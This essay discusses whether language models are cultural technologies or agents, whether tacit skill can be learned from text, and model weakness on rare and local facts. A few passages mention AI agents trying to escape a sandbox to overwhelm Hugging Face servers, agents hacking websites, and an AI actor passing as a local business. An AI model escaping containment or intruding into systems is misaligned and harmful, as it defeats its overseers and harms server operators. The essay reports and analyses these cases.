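The situated view and the sufficiency view disagree about how far an AI would get, but both treat it as an actor pursuing goals. In an article in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans reject this picture, calling the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and ask who gains and who loses when people use such a technology.

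They agree with the sufficiency view that text carries a vast amount of culture, including practical know-how. They also agree with the situated view that storing this culture doesn't make a model powerful, but their reason differs from Chollet's. He thinks a mind achieves little without the right surroundings, while they deny that a large model is a mind with aims of its own.

### Passing on culture

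*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how people pass culture to each other, as printing and sound recording did. It compares language models to the drawers of index cards that library readers used to find books. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers developers paid to rate the model's answers.

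Shalizi borrows a distinction from Jacques Barzun's 1959 book *The House of Intellect*. Intelligence belongs to a living person and dies with them. Intellect is intelligence that people have stored in shared signs and habits, such as the alphabet, which millions learn though they could never have invented it. Shalizi thinks large models offer intellect in this sense. They have learned nearly all the formulas and templates of written culture, including many that experienced writers follow without noticing. This concedes more to the sufficiency view than it may seem to, because it means that text can pass on some of what its authors could not have stated.

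As Farrell (2025) explains in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Gopnik and two co-authors argued that children find out how the world works by exploring it, while a model has only the record of other people's exploring. On this account, models should be good at passing knowledge on and poor at adding to it.

Later developments have counted against that part of the view. In April 2025 Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies accomplish things beyond any single human mind, and that he had no idea what comparable feats models might perform. Eighteen months later, Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, acknowledged that AI agents were solving major open problems in mathematics. Mathematics suits a system without contact with the outside world, since a computer can check a proof. The results are therefore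 weak evidence about whether a model could discover how a particular harbour or ministry works. But a model that learned from stored culture has evidently produced results that were not already in it.

### What a summary keeps and what it drops

The comparison with markets and bureaucracies rests on the idea of a lossy summary, which Farrell and colleagues describe as "incomplete, selective, and uninvertible". "Uninvertible" means that nobody can reconstruct the original from the summary. When the price of copper rises, a manufacturer knows that it pays to use less, but can't tell from the price whether a mine has flooded or another industry has started buying. Large societies depend on such summaries because nobody could handle the full detail, but what they leave out can do damage. According to Farrell and colleagues, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and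 paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building.

In *AI as Social Technology*, their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi take a more detailed example from the historian William Cronon. The national grain market that grew up in nineteenth-century Chicago needed a few broad grades so that buyers could tell good grain from bad without inspecting it. A grade recorded the rough quality of a load but left out every difference within the grade and anything else a buyer might have noticed by looking.

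Anyone who could still see those differences could profit from them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the top grade allowed up to 5% dirt. The owner of a grain elevator, a tall warehouse for grain from many farms, could mix 100 bushels containing 2% dirt with 60 bushels containing 10%, and sell all 160 as top grade, since the mixture would contain exactly 5%. He had bought the 60 dirtier bushels at a low price, and had paid no more for the 100 cleaner ones than for grain that barely qualified as top grade. Cronon describes real mixing of this kind. Farmers felt robbed, but they found it hard to organise against the system because it looked technical and its unfairness was difficult to explain.

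A language model also summarises the text it learned from. Shalizi explains that training teaches it which different-looking passages to treat as similar. This lets the model answer new requests sensibly, but it also determines which distinctions the model ignores. The grain grades were simple enough for a merchant to know what they left out. Farrell and Shalizi point out that it is practically impossible to know what a language model has left out, and that the model may give no sign that a case is unusual. They expect people harmed by AI systems to have trouble explaining how they were harmed, as the farmers did.

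However, lossiness can't show that a model isn't an agent. According to the same essay, every organism works with simplified representations of its surroundings. Macaques, for example, use signals of submission to track who would beat whom, so they don't have to remember every fight, and few people would deny that macaques act for themselves.

### Who gains from the summaries

The elevator owners profited because they owned the elevators and could examine the grain. Farrell and colleagues expect AI to shift influence in a similar way, towards those who can fully deploy the models and away from the people who supply the data and the people the models are used on. They add that a few owners control the largest systems and may keep most of the benefits. They still think AI's effects might rival those of print or bureaucracy.

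Farrell and Shalizi discuss the example of China, where senior officials have trouble finding out what their subordinates are doing and so have judged provincial administrators by figures such as economic growth. The administrators learned to manipulate the figures. If the leadership turned to reports written by language models, local officials could still tell their staff what to put in the documents that the models read. Farrell and Shalizi decline to predict which side would win. They describe a contest between people in which each side tries to use the model to its advantage.

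### What changes when models act

In 2025 Shalizi wrote that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that telling one to "be an agent" only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He thought worrying about uncontrollable AI made as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues running wild. The *Science* article allowed that someone might one day build an artificial agent, but denied that making language models larger would produce one.

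By late 2026 models were completing long tasks as agents, and the view had shifted. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, now compares AI to the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander the Great's conquests, expanded to include "enormous swathes of practical written knowledge" and animated so that the story acts itself out on the world. He still denies that this is an individual intelligence in the making, but the comparison to a card catalogue no longer fits, because a catalogue doesn't act. Shalizi and Farrell themselves mention OpenAI agents that tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed test environment, to overwhelm the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The people responsible for those servers would have faced much the same problem whether the agents wanted something or were playing a part.

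The same applies to a related account by Murray Shanahan and two co-authors, which Farrell discusses in his 2025 survey of cultural theories. They describe a language model as holding many possible characters at once and narrowing them down as a conversation proceeds. With a suitable prompt, it will play the rogue AI of science fiction, though in their view there is no true self behind the role. That may be right, but an agent playing a thief can still empty a bank account if it has the password.

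A narrower claim about authority can survive. An AI agent that places an order is using permission that its owner gave and can withdraw, however well the agent understands the business. Put this way, the view no longer depends on what models can do and is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power.

The narrower claim is easier to defend but rules out less. Owners can change the arrangement it describes by delegating authority to a model, and even without formal delegation a model may influence how officials use their own authority. *AI as Social Technology* mentions a senior Pentagon official who wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. The employees would still decide, but after reading a model's interpretation of what the strategy permits. Farrell and Shalizi note that the answers could vary with the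 wording of the question, and that officials with their own agendas could exploit this. Such a model would influence decisions, but not necessarily toward goals of its own, if it had any.

Strategic leverage doesn't always require authority either. An intruder who takes over a company's network controls it without any right to do so until someone removes him. When models only answered questions, these writers could reply that a model would never attempt a break-in. They now accept that agents hack into websites, so they would need to argue that such intrusions can't lead to lasting power. That is a claim about security and law enforcement, not about the nature of language models.

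### Whether a bureaucracy is itself a powerful agent

The comparison with bureaucracies suggests that missing local knowledge may limit what an actor can achieve on purpose more than it limits the harm the actor can do. A ministry knows a country mostly through forms and statistics, yet it can tax and imprison people even when its information is inaccurate. In Maoist China, according to research by Jeremy Wallace that Farrell and Shalizi cite, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The state lacked local knowledge that any villager had, but it could still seize the grain, with results its leaders presumably did not intend.

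Farrell, Shalizi and Evans co-wrote the *Science* article, but their other writing differs on whether such an institution is an agent. The article warns that it is easy to treat markets and states as though they were agents, much as storytellers invent characters. *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025) quotes an older essay by Shalizi that allows markets and bureaucracies a "drive" to expand but rejects "agenda" and "purpose" as too human. Evans has since gone further. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) says that a corporation or state "acts with collective agency that no individual member can fully control". It gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and says the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

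Deciding whether a ministry is an agent doesn't help the argument that models lack power because they resemble bureaucracies. If a ministry is an agent, then something built from files and lossy statistics can be an agent, and a model might be one too. If it isn't, it can still run a prison system without having purposes, so a lack of purposes doesn't guarantee that a model will be weak. A ministry's power comes from the law behind it, its budget and the staff who carry out its instructions. A model by itself is more like the ministry's filing cabinets, because it has no legal authority, budget or staff.

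An AI agent can do some of the work of an institution's staff, as well as store culture. Shalizi recounts how Herbert Simon and Allen Newell first ran their theorem-proving program in January 1956, before their computer arrived. They gave instruction cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, and each person carried out one part of the program when called on. The group proved the theorems it was given. Programs may likewise be able to take people's places in an organisation. Evans and colleagues observe that a courtroom works because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined positions, whoever occupies them. An agent that filled an official's position would exercise the powers of the office without earning any standing of its own. The institution would still hold the power, but if AI agents did most of its work, that would no longer mean people held it.

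Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could take over a bureaucracy in this way. Officials at every level have to balance goals that have no common measure, and they do it by adjusting to one another. The Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency of the Depression, had to choose between helping the unemployed at once and stimulating the wider economy, and no calculation could settle the right trade-off. An AI would not find the correct answer, since there isn't one, but human officials had no formula either, and an agent could hold the post and settle the matter as imperfectly as they did. The essay takes a stronger point from work by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, which is that a clerk who meets a strange case uses it to understand the policy better, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with misplaced confidence. Researchers can test how far this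 holds for agents that can ask questions and keep notes.

It also matters whom officials obey. Farrell (2026), in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, contrasts two groups of would-be reformers. Supporters of DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal government, wanted officials to answer mainly to the people at the top. The other group wants to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. Human staff can delay, reinterpret or refuse an order, which frustrates leaders but also restrains them. A leader who replaced those officials with obedient AI agents would gain the power that the officials now hold because they can resist. If the agents disobeyed, the leader would already have removed many of the people who might have stopped them.

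## Whether unwritten skill can be learned from written text

Shalizi thinks that text passes on conventions that experienced writers follow without noticing. A defender of the situated view can accept this about writing and still doubt that it holds for treating a patient or running a laboratory, where most of the skill is never written down. The first disagreement between the two positions is about how much tacit knowledge a learner can recover from what skilled people have written.

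### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that text alone is not enough for understanding. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then starts answering one islander in the other's place. It can manage small talk, but when the islander asks how to fight off a bear with a few sticks, it cannot give a useful answer. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, notes that the octopus implicitly stands for language models, and that Bender and Koller thought harder questions would necessarily expose its shallow understanding.

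The argument assumes that the octopus gets only signals. It has no pictures of bears or sticks, can't watch what the islanders do after reading a message, and can't try anything itself. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, so a learner that meets only words has no data about that relation. Their conclusion nearly follows from this definition. They allow that a system trained on more than bare text might learn some meaning, and current models do get more than text, through images, rewards in training and the use of tools.

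The octopus has also heard from only two people, who may never have mentioned bears before. A language model has read what many people wrote about bears, and today's models give sensible answers to questions of this kind. Those answers don't prove that the models understand what a bear is, but for the question of power, it matters more whether the advice works.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more direct reply. A neural network represents each word or picture as a long list of numbers, and things with similar meanings get similar lists. The paper argues that models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, learn much the same pattern of similarities, so the statistics of text can carry some information about the world the text describes. That pattern may still leave something out, just as a table of distances between towns is enough to draw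 a map with the towns correctly spaced but doesn't show which way is north or what any of the towns looks like.

### What people born blind know about appearance

People blind from birth have never seen a colour, so their knowledge of colour is a test of how much language can convey. According to *Current Perspectives on Abstract Concepts and Future Research Directions*, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green, and they can reason about the causes of colours. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people did, though less strongly.

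The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues Judy Kim and Giulia Elli tested what people born blind know about the appearance of animals. Their blind and sighted participants agreed substantially about size, height, shape and texture. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports, for example, that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. The blind participants weren't necessarily the ones who were wrong, since a dairy cow outweighs most bears.

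Blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they mainly remembered descriptions they had heard. Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that their blind participants mostly inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. Someone who knows that an animal is a mammal can infer that it probably has fur, but not what colour the fur is. A model that learns from text may likewise do well on unstated facts that follow from a general pattern and badly on arbitrary ones.

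People may also know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but ignored colour when they sorted the same items into groups. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people agreed less about which birds resemble each other than about which mammals or places do. It also notes that sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on looks for such judgments, while experts and people who live closer to nature pay more attention to how animals behave. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect a different way of sorting birds rather than a lack of knowledge.

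These results count against the claim that a learner must perceive something to know much about it. They are weaker evidence about a learner that perceives nothing, because blind people have hands, ears and a lifetime of conversation with people who can see the things they discuss. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind participants used gestures less often than sighted ones to depict animals and objects that people don't handle, but just as often for objects that people do handle, so direct experience still made a difference where they had it. Nearly all of this is also knowledge about things rather than practical skill. Someone born blind may know that orange is close to red, for example, and still need help matching a shirt to trousers.

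### Fluency without practice

The sociologist Harry Collins has long studied how skill passes between scientists. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he describes laboratories that tried to build a new type of laser. Someone working only from the circuit diagram would naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram left this out, but Collins could explain it in a few sentences, and a model can learn such a detail once someone writes it down.

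Collins later spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, he became so immersed in their culture and language that he could essentially pass as one of them. He calls this "interactional expertise", which means being fluent in the language of a specialism without being able to practise it. To test it, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions about the field. Other physicists compared the answers and mostly failed to pick out the sociologist. *Faking versus making* points out that he didn't know enough mathematics to do the physics himself.

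So a person can learn to talk like an expert without doing the expert's work. This seems to favour the sufficiency view, but Collins learned mainly by talking with physicists in person, and he thinks this matters. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that new scientific knowledge forms largely in conversations within closed groups of experts, which language models don't have access to. On their account, models should be fairly reliable about settled science, which is well documented, and less reliable about the latest research.

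Their main example is a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. Its author was a physics professor, and one physicist conceded, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists Collins consulted still decided not to study it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal and the paper cited a small circle of people, and the argument resembled other crank attacks on relativity.

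An AI agent could check several of these things in a citation database, but it would struggle to copy the simplest test, which is whether the reader has heard of the journal. Physicists can use this test because they learn during their training which journals to read. A model trained on a large share of the web may have encountered the fringe journals too, so recognising a name is much weaker evidence that the journal is worth reading.

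The obstacle is partly a lack of access to conversation. Collins and Thorne treat emails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of their conversation. So a research group that let an agent read its messages would give it some of this talk, though not what people say over lunch.

Collins and Thorne also explain more broadly how models improve, using a trick version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between three doors. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, but about a year later models were getting it right. They attribute the change to what people had written about the puzzle in the meantime, or to corrections developers made by hand, and not to better reasoning. When they invented another version, a panel of models gave starkly different answers from a panel of humans. Collins and Thorne expect models to catch up on that one in the same way.

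This explanation is hard to refute if every later success counts as something the model learned from people. A fair test would use puzzles that nobody has discussed and count only the first attempt. The open mathematical problems that AI agents have solved come close to such a test. They are strong evidence against this explanation, but they don't address Collins and Thorne's narrower point about private conversations among experts.

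### Skills that consist of words

The evidence that unwritten skill can be learned from text is most favourable where the skilled work is writing. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Its developers had trained it on earlier chats, labelled with their outcomes and whether the worker was a top performer. Because the company introduced the assistant gradually, the economists could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting for it.

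The assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by about 15% on average. The least experienced and least skilled workers gained about 30%. The best and most experienced gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. One would expect this pattern if the assistant passed the habits of good workers on to the rest. Novices also kept some of their improvement during software outages, which suggests they had learned something and weren't just copying its suggestions. However, the assistant also linked to the company's technical documents, so part of the gain may have come from finding written information faster.

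In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at whether a model can draw out what experts can't explain. They used 700 excerpts from online mathematics lessons, each ending with a mistake by a young pupil. For every mistake, they had one reply by a novice tutor and one by an expert. They gave examples to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and asked it to write down the steps experts follow when they respond. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

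The team then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and divided them into five groups, with 85 to 99 in each after exclusions. One group received the guide based on interviews, three groups each received a different guide written by the model, and one received no guide. All of them wrote replies to new mistakes. The guides that the model had drawn from real conversations brought the novices closer to the experts than the interview guide did, so the experts' behaviour contained useful information that they had left out of their own explanations.

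This result supports Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, because the experts' own account was incomplete. It also shows that a machine can recover from written traces some of what they left out. However, the study did not measure whether pupils learned more. Its main measure was GPT-4o's rating of how useful, caring and human the replies sounded, which experienced tutors checked on a sample. The advantage also depended on giving the model enough examples of experts at work, so general training data were not an adequate substitute.

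When customer support or tutoring is done by typing, the transcript contains everything the customer or pupil receives. A surgeon's notes, by contrast, record almost nothing of what the surgeon's hands did. Success in learning from transcripts is therefore good evidence about negotiation by email or office correspondence, but much weaker evidence about surgery.

### Expert answers and novice hands

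Laboratory biology allows a direct comparison between how well AI answers questions about a skill and how well it helps people use it. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Answering such questions means working out what has probably gone wrong in an experiment, which takes more than textbook facts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices who used models on a range of screen-based biology tasks did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts.

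The results in the laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025. Both groups worked for eight weeks without a human teacher. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

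People with access to the models got further than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. On one core task, growing cells, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, although chance could explain that difference. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out either a modest harm or a doubling. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial was likely to miss all but a very large effect.

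More than half of the novices managed to grow cells with no mentor and no AI, although this task was supposed to depend on skills people pick up from a mentor. Videos, written instructions and repeated attempts were evidently enough for many of them. This weakens the explanation that the models had the biological knowledge but the novices lacked the manual skill. Some evidence does support that explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey technique better than a text conversation does.

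*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the chat logs and notebooks, found that the models were part of the problem. It looked at a task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that many of them had used a wrong combination or method, and that only 29 people had ever been in a position to succeed. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. The lower figure had made manual skill look like the main obstacle. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so the higher figure doesn't show how the others would have done with better advice.

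Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore poor evidence that text leaves out what a novice needs, because its models often failed to supply what text does contain. Repeating the trial with current models could separate the two explanations. If the advice were nearly always right and the novices still failed, there would be a much stronger case that a lack of manual skill is a barrier.

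### Talking, advising and doing

Talking about a skill, advising someone who has it, and exercising it each require a learner to have different abilities. Collins's test and the virology questions measure the ability to talk about a skill. Whoever writes the question has already decided what is relevant and described it in the right terms, and the learner only has to give a good answer. Models now do this very well, in some fields better than most specialists.

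How well advice works also depends on the person receiving it. A skilled technician notices that a sample looks odd, mentions it, and ignores a suggestion that makes no sense. Hong and colleagues think that novices may lack the knowledge to do any of this, which could explain why models seem to help trained researchers more. Their trial tested an unusually hard form of advising, because nobody doing the lab work was skilled at it. An AI trying to get laboratory work done would have less trouble if it could hire a skilled technician.

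An adviser must also judge what to do next, and even recent models have been weak at this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points at which real laboratories had to choose their next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The company behind the test based these criteria on what the laboratories had decided, so an agent could lose marks for proposing a different experiment that was just as good. But the agents interpreted earlier results well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. They lacked a sense of which knowledge mattered at that moment, and that sense is much of what people mean by experience.

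Using a manual skill requires a body or a machine. Some engineers instead build equipment that makes the skill unnecessary. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the instruments. The agents never had to learn to hold a pipette. Human skill was still necessary, because people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its materials, and stepped in when equipment failed, but the person requesting an experiment didn't need that skill.

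When work is done in words, advising on it is almost the same as doing it. The customer-support assistant wrote replies that a worker could send unchanged, and an agent with access to the chat window could have sent them itself. Bargaining, recruiting and running an office by email are more like customer support than like laboratory work, and they are also more useful to an actor seeking strategic leverage. AI can learn a good deal from text about how skilled people do these things, at least when the other side wants to cooperate, as in customer support.

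## What models do not know about rare facts and particular places

A model can learn the habits of good support workers from thousands of chats, but the most a small town can spend on equipment without seeking bids may appear in a single set of council minutes. Researchers call facts that appear in very few documents long-tail knowledge, because a chart that ranks things by how often people write about them falls steeply and then flattens into a long, low tail.

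Training data has this shape too. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places and other named things in the training text of OLMo, a model whose developers publish their data. The counts had a long tail even though the text runs to 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *LMEnt* (2025) found that 99.7% of Wikipedia's subjects fall outside the small group that other pages mention most.

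### Why a model learns little from a few documents

A fact that appears in thousands of documents, in many different wordings, causes thousands of small changes to a model's weights during training. A fact that appears in one document may cause only one or a few, because developers usually train on the same data a small number of times, and later training on other text can undo those changes. If the fact is arbitrary, such as a river's length, the model can't work it out from general patterns.

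Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect on models of that time. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. If the question asked for the city where Dante was born, a document counted if it mentioned Dante and Florence. The count was rough, because many matching documents didn't answer the question. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% answered the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

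BLOOM, the largest model they tested, has 176 billion weights. It answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 matching documents, and just over 55% when there were about 10,000. That is a rise of 30 points over three tenfold increases, or about 10 points for each. If the line between the two ends is straight, accuracy with *n* matching documents is roughly

15 + 10 × log₁₀(*n*) per cent,

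which gives 35% for 100 documents and 45% for 1,000. The first 10 points cost 90 extra documents, and the last 10 cost 9,000. Since only a third of the matching documents contained the answer, "10 documents" on this scale may mean that three or four of them stated the fact.

Two of the study's results are evidence against the idea that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rarest facts. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many matching documents. It changed little on those with few, because the original model had already done badly on them.

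Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more data would solve the problem, because the five large text collections they compared mostly covered the same facts well or badly. They did not expect larger models to be enough either. Their two estimates of the size a model would need to do well on rare facts are a quadrillion weights, thousands of times the size of BLOOM, and more than a quintillion, millions of times its size. Extrapolating that far is a poor guide to what later models can do, particularly since developers have changed their training methods.

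### How much rarity still matters

Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find that models are much less accurate on obscure subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped questions by how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. For the least-viewed subjects, 5% of answers were right, compared with 52% for the most-viewed.

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had three AI models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, then used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. The software found support for 74–88% of the claims that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, made about well-known subjects, and for 50–63% of its claims about rare ones. A typical answer contained 25 to 30 claims, so an answer about a rare subject had roughly 10 to 15 that the software couldn't confirm, though some of those may have been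 true. Wikipedia also covers rare subjects in less detail. The researchers added pages that link to those subjects, but limits in the checking could still account for part of the gap.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) measured errors and omissions separately. GPT-5.4 produced 39% of the reference facts about the best-documented subjects but only 24% of those about the least documented. The share of its statements that were correct barely changed, from 79% to 76%, so its problem with obscure subjects was mostly omission. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 left more out and also made more mistakes, with accuracy falling from 63% to 51%. None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, which probably recall more, so the current size of the gap is uncertain.

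### Places with little written about them

Rivers show how little is written about many places. Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, lists 426,449 of them. Braslavski and colleagues found that 40,914 had a page in the English Wikipedia and that only 17,783 of those pages were more than a stub, an article that editors have marked as too short. The researchers left out rivers with very little text because they could not have checked answers about them, so even the "rare" rivers in their test, such as the Yare in England, are among the best-documented 5%. A stream that matters only to one district has far less written about it.

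Some parts of the world are also covered much better than others. Of the 3,706 natural disasters with an English Wikipedia page, Wikidata places only 88 in Africa. It gives no location for more than a third of the 3,706, and many of those are hurricanes at sea. Even so, the low figure for Africa probably has more to do with who writes the English Wikipedia than with where disasters happen.

It is less clear whether models do worse on some regions for any reason beyond this. *ListQA* (2026) tested models on giving facts as lists. Models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian subjects and best on the Americas and Europe, but 78% of the material concerns North America, so the scores for other regions come from much smaller samples. Braslavski and colleagues found no clear geographic bias, perhaps because they kept only subjects with a reasonably full English page. A model may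 do badly on an African river mainly because few people have written about it, rather than because of its location. If so, the regional gap would reappear for all the rivers their test left out.

Braslavski and colleagues describe earlier studies in which models wrote more accurately in languages with a lot of available text. One of these, from 2024, found that models also wrote better about people from Western countries, whichever language they used. Readers of different languages also look up different things. For natural disasters, the correlation between English and Chinese page views was only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An earthquake that many Chinese readers know about may be a rare fact to a model that has learned mostly from English.

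Some records are not online in any language. Training collections do not include land registers that exist only on paper in district offices, or files that companies keep private.

### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know something can admit it or make up an answer. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions from business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

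wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all its answers. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, thus guessed more often than its predecessor.

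A high hallucination rate does less damage when a model knows a lot, because the rate covers only the questions the model doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5 in every 100 questions overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it must have got about 12 in 100 wrong, a hallucination rate of about 57%.

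| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right answers as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 87% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than the other two, but users have somewhat more reason to check its definite answers. All three do much better than most models did a year earlier. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, it found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The company has since made the test harder by removing questions that most models could answer.

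The test doesn't cover particular places, so the rates there could be higher or lower. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that when models fail on rare facts, they often invent answers. Places are also easy to confuse because so many share a name. The English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 river names shared by more than one river.

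For an agent, a confident mistake about a place is usually worse than not knowing. Decatur, the small town whose aldermen declared an emergency over a broken pump shaft, shares its name with much larger cities in Alabama, Georgia and Illinois. An agent that knows it has never seen the town's purchasing rules will look them up or call the clerk, but one that has confused them with the Illinois city's rules has no reason to check and may order a pump the town can't legally pay for. Residents would notice the mistake at once, which would matter a great deal to an actor trying to pass as a local business.

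Copies of one model may all make the same mistake about Decatur, so their agreement would not be good evidence that they were right. But developers can at least partly control guessing. The low rates of the two Gemini models show that a strong model can decline to answer most of what it doesn't know, and a developer could also require an agent to look up every local fact before acting on it.

### Looking it up or asking someone

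The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. Kandpal and colleagues first gave models from the GPT-Neo family the paragraph that contained the answer. Accuracy rose dramatically, and the models did better on rare facts than on common ones. The researchers then used an ordinary keyword search to supply three paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models did better at every level of rarity than they had without help, and gained most on rare facts. So even these small early models could use rare facts that they had trouble recalling.

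Rarity still matters when a system can look facts up. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested systems that use Wikipedia and Wikidata to answer questions about pictures. The paper's own system answered 74% of questions correctly when the subject's page had more than 10,000 views a month, but 41% when it had fewer than 100. A rival system scored 71% and 40%.

The same paper sorted 1,200 of the failures by cause. In 26%, the subject was missing from the collection. In 12%, the collection contained the subject but the search missed it, and in 8% the system found the right text and still answered wrongly. The rest had other causes, such as ambiguous questions or misread writing in the picture. Wikipedia is only a small part of the web, so an agent that can search the whole web would find some of the missing subjects, but it would also have to distinguish between more places with the same name.

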